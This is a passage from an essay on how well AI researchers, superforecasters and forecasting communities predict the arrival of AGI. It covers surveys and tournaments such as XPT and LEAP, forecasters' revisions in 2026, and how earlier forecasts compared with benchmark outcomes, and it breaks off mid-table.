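AI researchers' technical knowledge should matter most on the question of whether today's methods can reach AGI, which Sarma and colleagues call "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people on this and other questions and published the findings in a March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies.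 O'Donovan and colleagues note that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The society's panel of 24 researchers also described what they thought was missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Researchers are well placed to give this kind of information.

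AGI still doesn't exist, so the 76% may be right. But anyone who took their answer to mean that progress would soon slow was wrong. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in early 2026 the length of software task the best model could complete about half the time rose from roughly five hours to twelve between two models released two and a half months apart, though the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, and replies that the agents solved the problem without that ability. The panel may have been right about what was missing and still have underestimated how much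 AI could do without it.

It's also unclear what respondents thought "current approaches" meant. Todd credits recent progress to training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power while they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A respondent who took the question to mean only bigger models could call the last three new approaches, while one who counted all four as current would have to explain why they have all kept working.

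Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the sceptical view, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the methods that would. METR's findings are relevant because, if AI already accounts for most of a large speed-up in Anthropic's progress, it might also help find whatever is missing. AGI could then come soon even if the 76% were right about scaling. However, METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear goals and checkable results, and inventing a new method may be a different kind of work.

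### Experts who changed their minds in 2026

A survey taken in one month can also miss how quickly well-informed people change their minds. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had recently pushed back his forecast. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, said in the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that many others had done the same as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

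By April Kokotajlo had reversed course, moving his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Cotra, whose biological anchors model was once central to the debate, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she considered that forecast much too conservative.

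The largest changes followed METR's report in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even his version of their model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November below 4%.

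Other people published forecasts in the following weeks. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave his in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed many of the revisions in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). They were forecasting different events:

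| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
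| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Lifland's group and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He also called on AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research, so it would be hard to dismiss his forecast as salesmanship.

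These forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds, and Patel cites it first among his evidence. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish academic Olle Häggström says that Christiano's interview with Patel pushed him further towards his current view that transformative events may be months away instead of years. Treating each of these as a separate expert judgement would mean counting some of the same evidence several times. People are also more likely to write a post when they have changed their minds than when they haven't, so public revisions exaggerate how far opinion has moved.

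Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress. The criticism rests on a rule of probability: a forecaster who is sure that next month's evidence will raise their estimate from 30% to 50% should say 50% now. New evidence can still surprise forecasters, but it shouldn't keep moving their estimates in the same direction. Kokotajlo's dates moved later before they moved earlier, so he seems less open to this criticism than someone whose dates only move earlier.

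*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people have now moved too far toward expecting it soon. Tadepalli had largely supported METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but grew less comfortable with that position. He thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate this work, but think progress will then slow because other fields lack the data AI needs to master them. METR's report contains no evidence on whether this slowdown will happen, and judging that requires knowledge of those fields as well as of AI.

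## What changes when experts forecast alongside trained forecasters?

AI researchers rarely find out how accurate their probability estimates are, whereas superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate estimates in past tournaments. Most superforecasters know much less about AI than the researchers do, so a study that includes both groups can show whether forecasting skill leads to different dates for AGI and whether either group can persuade the other.

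### Where superforecasters come from

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own field.

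In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a competition between teams to forecast world events. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore entered a team of thousands of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. They gave some volunteers a short course in probability and had some work in groups, and both improved accuracy.

The organisers used the Brier score to grade each forecast once they knew the outcome. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

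The project called the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the next year. They stayed accurate over several years, according to research cited by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. (People can now also earn the title through a strong record on a public forecasting website, Good Judgment Open.)

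The skill is real, but most of the tournament questions were geopolitical and resolved within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell close to chance for events five years away. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. AGI is technical and unprecedented, and it may be distant.

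### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone. They then joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated and revised again. In the final stage, participants could make further revisions.

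Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so for long-run questions the organisers had participants predict each other's forecasts. They paid bonuses to those who predicted accurately and wrote persuasive arguments. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question, since they expect others to do the same. But if the whole group shares a mistake, the most accurate prediction of the group's forecasts will include that mistake.

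Two of the questions were close to asking when AGI will arrive. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass four tests:

- a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out
- difficult questions from many fields
- programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play

The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm that AGI exists. These are the median answers at the end of the tournament:

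| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of 50% chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The last column is based on only nine people for advanced AI and five for Bostrom. The experts also weren't typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. A reader quotes these figures in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

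The two groups of forecasters had access to much the same arguments. One team attributed its disagreement to whether people extrapolated from the impressive models of the past year or two or from AI's roughly 75-year history, which had disappointed many optimists. Those who expected AGI later also pointed to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Others doubted that researchers would bother to test one system on these four tasks. Some forecasters allowed for advanced AI never arriving, because they saw more than a 5% chance that humanity would die out first.

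Superforecasters' answers also depend on the wording. In the institute's follow-up questionnaire after the tournament, which involved no discussion and no reward for accuracy, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has an equally profound effect. A straight line between the tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 would put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070 at about 42%. Bostrom might apply an easier test than full substitution, but the gap is still large.

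Some answers contradicted each other outright. The questionnaire included the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year, by 2070 and by 2100:

| Median chance of growth above 15% | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only | 15% | 5% |

Any such year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. If the same people answered both questions and each was consistent, the medians would be in the right order too. Some people in every group must therefore have contradicted themselves, although the superforecasters' medians were only slightly out of order. (The two questions were worded differently, and the first described such growth as "transformative AI".)

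### Did debate bring the groups together?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and trained forecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The paper mainly concerns catastrophic risk, but the two groups' forecast dates for advanced AI were also still 14 years apart at the end.

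The superforecasters did move closer to one another. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts, though with five experts a single changed answer could cause that increase. As with Delphi, convergence alone doesn't show that the superforecasters learned from each other.

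Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, because someone who learns that many well-informed people disagree with them should usually move at least partway towards their view. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to support what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

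Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalls waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. The teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. According to a commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many superforecasters had fewer experts to argue with than planned. The XPT is therefore good evidence that months of written exchanges change few minds, but weaker evidence about whether two people could change each other's minds by talking.

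### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, which the institute launched in June 2025, uses repeated surveys in place of team debate. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and they write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

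Forecasters' written reasons can reveal disagreements that don't show up in their numbers. In the survey of late 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, including how much capacity the world's largest data centres would have by the end of 2030. But panellists gave explanations with very different implications for AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff.

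Experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed in LEAP, unlike in the XPT. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. When experts and superforecasters differed in the early surveys, the experts tended to expect more progress.

By the survey of April and May 2026, this had reversed on some important questions. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

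### What the 2050 median leaves out

The experts' 2050 assumes that the panel recognises AGI this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers every point on their curve:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

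In the XPT in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Superforecasters' overall answers in LEAP in 2026 imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, so at least that much by 2050. The experts' chance for 2050 was 45.5% in the XPT and about 40% in LEAP. The gap between the two groups therefore seems to have closed mostly because superforecasters came to expect AGI sooner. The comparison is rough, because the panels had different members and LEAP relies on the judgement of a majority of panellists, who may be harder or easier to convince than Bostrom.

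LEAP can't yet show how individual panellists' AGI dates have changed, because the only question repeated from the first survey was about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists rated that impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

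The forecasts moved little, given nine months of fast progress. Still, the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, and most of the movement again came from the superforecasters. Events may have changed their minds, which four months of argument in the XPT had not done.

### How much do the experts disagree?

A forecast can be uncertain because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues measured both wherever the questions in the first three LEAP surveys allowed it. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

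Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast then has a variance of 100, the square of its standard deviation. The central years are each 10 years from their average, 2050, so the variance between the experts is also 100. The combined variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, and the combined standard deviation is √200, or about 14 years. Compared with the combined forecast, either expert's alone is about 30% too narrow and centred 10 years too early or too late.

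LEAP's AGI forecast has the same problem if its quartiles, 2039 and 2065, are medians of individual answers, as they appear to be. They would then show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts' dates differ. The AGI question came later than the surveys that Murphy and colleagues analysed, so the split between these two sources of uncertainty could be different. If it is also about even, the range for the whole panel would be roughly √2 times as wide, or 37 years instead of 26.

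### Asking what would change their minds

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study to understand such disagreements in a more targeted way. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, for the probability that AI would greatly speed up AI research, overall and then if AI first passed certain tests.

The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an older one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace.

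| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concludes that most of the disagreement about acceleration is about whether AI will be able to do such projects. Participants would have learned much less from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many already expected that by 2027.

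The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The pilot included four extreme events, among them world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their written reasons suggest that this was because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes.

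The pilot had only eighteen participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians substantially. People may also promise to change their minds and then find reasons not to when the evidence arrives. Even so, the pilot identified a specific test that might settle part of the dispute, which the XPT's long debates largely failed to do.

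### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, has two AGI questions, each with almost 2,000 forecasters. One is about "weakly general AI", a single system that can do several things a typical graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the maths part of the SAT (an American university entrance test) from a picture and explore every room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The other is about "general AI", which must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

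In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The community saw about an even chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

Both forecasts have moved a long way. In early 2020 the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI in 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By 2023 the expected date was January 2026, which has since passed. For general AI, the community's forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away. The median was April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki, and then moved more than two years earlier within months. In the year before that, it had moved two years later, according to 80,000 Hours.

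The Metaculus community was also far from the superforecasters when the XPT ended in October 2022. The superforecasters forecast "advanced AI" for 2060, while the community's medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. Hadshar judges the XPT's "advanced AI" to be harder than weakly general AI and easier than general AI, so Metaculus users would presumably have dated it between 2028 and 2040.

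One explanation is that people who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually interested in it. The same is true of Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI could pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. The XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed. The tests differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap between forecasters with excellent records. Samotsvety's members may have known something useful about AI, or they may have followed it closely because they already expected a lot from it.

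Metaculus's definition also explains much of the gap between its forecast of 2030 and LEAP's forecast of the 2050s. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it requires a system to assemble a model car, and robotics lags behind other AI. It also considers the definition too lax because nothing in it tests whether a system can work on a long project or have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, which LEAP's test requires. If laboratories have lost interest in old Atari games, as some XPT forecasters anticipated, the date for weakly general AI may also partly depend on when someone chooses to run the tests.

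People may soon consult AI systems instead of superforecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. One piece of evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement about a forecasting benchmark, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison are a snapshot from 2024. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, a live contest that Alexander also cites.

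AI forecasters could make elicitation much cheaper. An organiser could ask one a hundred versions of the AGI question in an afternoon and see which wordings change the answer. But Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how quickly AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less traditional questions, such as conditional ones. Their reputation, like that of the superforecasters, comes from forecasting events that resolve soon.

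## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been so far?

Nobody can fully score forecasts of AGI's arrival until AGI exists. Some of the years that experts named have passed, but experts mostly gave AGI only a small chance of arriving by then. For instance, the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and so a 90% chance of not arriving. A sceptic who gave it a 1% chance of arriving would have considered its absence 99% likely. HLMI did not arrive, which favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 99 to 90 and is therefore very weak evidence.

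Donald Michie's 1972 survey is the only one of the main surveys whose median year, 2022, has passed. At least half of his respondents gave a date that turned out too early, although someone who chose "50 years" may have meant only about half a century. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from public predictions made since the 1950s and forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores and company revenue.

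### Predictions since the 1950s

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, and the predictions most commonly put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

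That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

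Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. AGI researchers placed 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Experts differed from outsiders and also differed a lot from each other. AI Impacts (2015) found the same in a cleaned version of the database. The median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members.

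Even without the error, the comparison could not have measured accuracy, because most of the dates were still in the future. It could only have shown whether the two groups gave similar answers. The database also overrepresents people who like to make predictions. For example, it counts Michie's 67 respondents as a single entry. AI Impacts compared the database with seven surveys of similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by around a decade. People with a startling date are presumably more eager to publish it. This bias is a reason to be careful with the common claim that AI experts have always been too optimistic. The claim is true of the earliest public predictions, all six of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away, but those came from a few outspoken people.

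One part of the 2012 analysis has held up better. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (0.13) between when a prediction was made and how many years away it placed AGI. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, even though the later ones had decades more evidence.

### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

ESPAI's questions about narrower tasks allow a more direct test. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared the 2016 respondents' median dates for 32 milestones with events up to mid-2023. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six were late. The median date for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. The only outcome outside the respondents' 90% intervals was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Alexander at first found this accuracy "mind-boggling".

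The even split is partly a result of when Alexander did the grading. All six of the early milestones had a median date of 2026. In 2023, a milestone dated 2026 could only be graded if it had come early, so none could count as late. The eleven milestones that respondents had dated to 2023 or before are a fairer test. AI had reached five of them, all within about a year of the expected date, and had not reached the other six. About half of a set of events should have happened by their median dates, so this is still a good result, though respondents were perhaps slightly optimistic.

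AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, and this time the respondents did badly. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded them, all earlier than expected. The direction of these errors means little, since the earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could yet have been late. The size of the errors is more worrying, because eight of the nine milestones came before the year by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening. Three had happened before AI Impacts sent out the questionnaire. For example, an AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the respondents didn't expect a machine able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

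Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include questions about the past, and decided they had misread the question. That can't explain why they expected five milestones to take between four and ten years when ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed. Because one product reached all five, however, these misses are closer to one surprise than to five. Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

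Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. The extreme version is Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. If respondents had particular dates in mind, those dates should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 unless new evidence changed them, whereas if they had a number of years in mind, the dates should have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

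The dates support this explanation. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 22 of them were exactly five or ten years away. Some of this clustering comes from the questionnaire, which asked half of the respondents about fixed intervals such as ten years. But people who habitually say "about seven years" will look prescient if they say it seven years before the event, and the 2016 respondents may have been lucky in this way.

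### The tournament's AI questions

The XPT took place in the same summer as the 2022 ESPAI, and its participants had more time and better incentives. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by then. Four concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

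| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four outcomes yields about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. This comparison greatly overstates the superforecasters' disadvantage because it treats the outcomes as independent, when the same few advances in language models improved the scores on all of these tests.

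Across all 38 questions, including those on climate, weapons and disease, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but no more accurate than mechanical forecasts based on either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favored these mechanical forecasts, because many were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

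The participants greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This was the biggest miss so far for forecasters of AI, but they had been answering different questions:

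| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | A leading lab could, within a year, build AI that solves long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves such a problem or substantially assists in solving it | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd, 2025 | As for LEAP | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

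The ESPAI respondents' forecasts were the least accurate. The wording of their question should have led to an earlier date than the others, because Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that test, the milestone came some time before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had solved only one problem and the question says "problems", but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The median respondent's date was therefore nearly three decades too late for an event that was less than two years away.

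LEAP asked its experts an easier question, because a human mathematician who relied heavily on AI would have been enough. Murphy and colleagues report a forecast of 60% by 2040, which looks reasonable in hindsight. The forecast of 10% by 2027 looks worse, but one such event can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The panellists also disagreed widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

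The panellists' written reasons help explain the spread in their forecasts. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this as concrete evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company solved one first, 20 months later, but the panellists who took Hassabis seriously made more accurate forecasts.

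Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) can't resolve until a journal publishes a proof, and its judges will also have to decide whether the AI worked independently. Only 17 people had made a forecast, so the median forecast deserves little weight.

Armstrong and Sotala had warned that this kind of event would be hard to date. They distinguished "grind" (progress that follows from enough money and labour) from "insight", and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. Most forecasters presumably put a Millennium Prize problem under insight. Todd similarly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, at which AI was improving every month, and having new ideas.

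### LEAP's forecasts meet 2026

Todd compared several other LEAP forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He is not a neutral judge, because he sat on the panel himself and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does report his own misses, and in the table his forecasts stand in where he gives only a rough description of the panel's:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
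|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panellists lower | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, by end of 2026 | Todd 23%, the average in each group well below that | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists with, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

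The errors are very large on the two benchmarks and much smaller on work and revenue. Even Todd, one of the panel's optimists, expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, which was more than three years too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR's time horizon. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, when the record was 1.5 hours. A model that METR added in May, before the survey closed, reached 3.1 hours. The median forecasts therefore allowed for almost no further progress in the more than seven months left in the year.

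Extrapolating the recent trend would have given a more accurate forecast than the experts did. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote at the start of April that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from an hour and a half on 20 April, it would reach between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

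Todd gives two reasons for his earlier mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a constant amount, but on many benchmarks steady progress multiplies a low score. If scores have doubled from 2% to 4% in a given period, they may later double from 10% to 20% in a period of the same length, when he would have expected a rise from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes are easy to make with a short series of data, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected them.

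### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Not everyone underestimated the benchmarks. Around the start of 2025 a group called AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 did. Most of those with experience in AI were fairly junior. Half of all the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which makes them far more bullish than ESPAI's respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

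| | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
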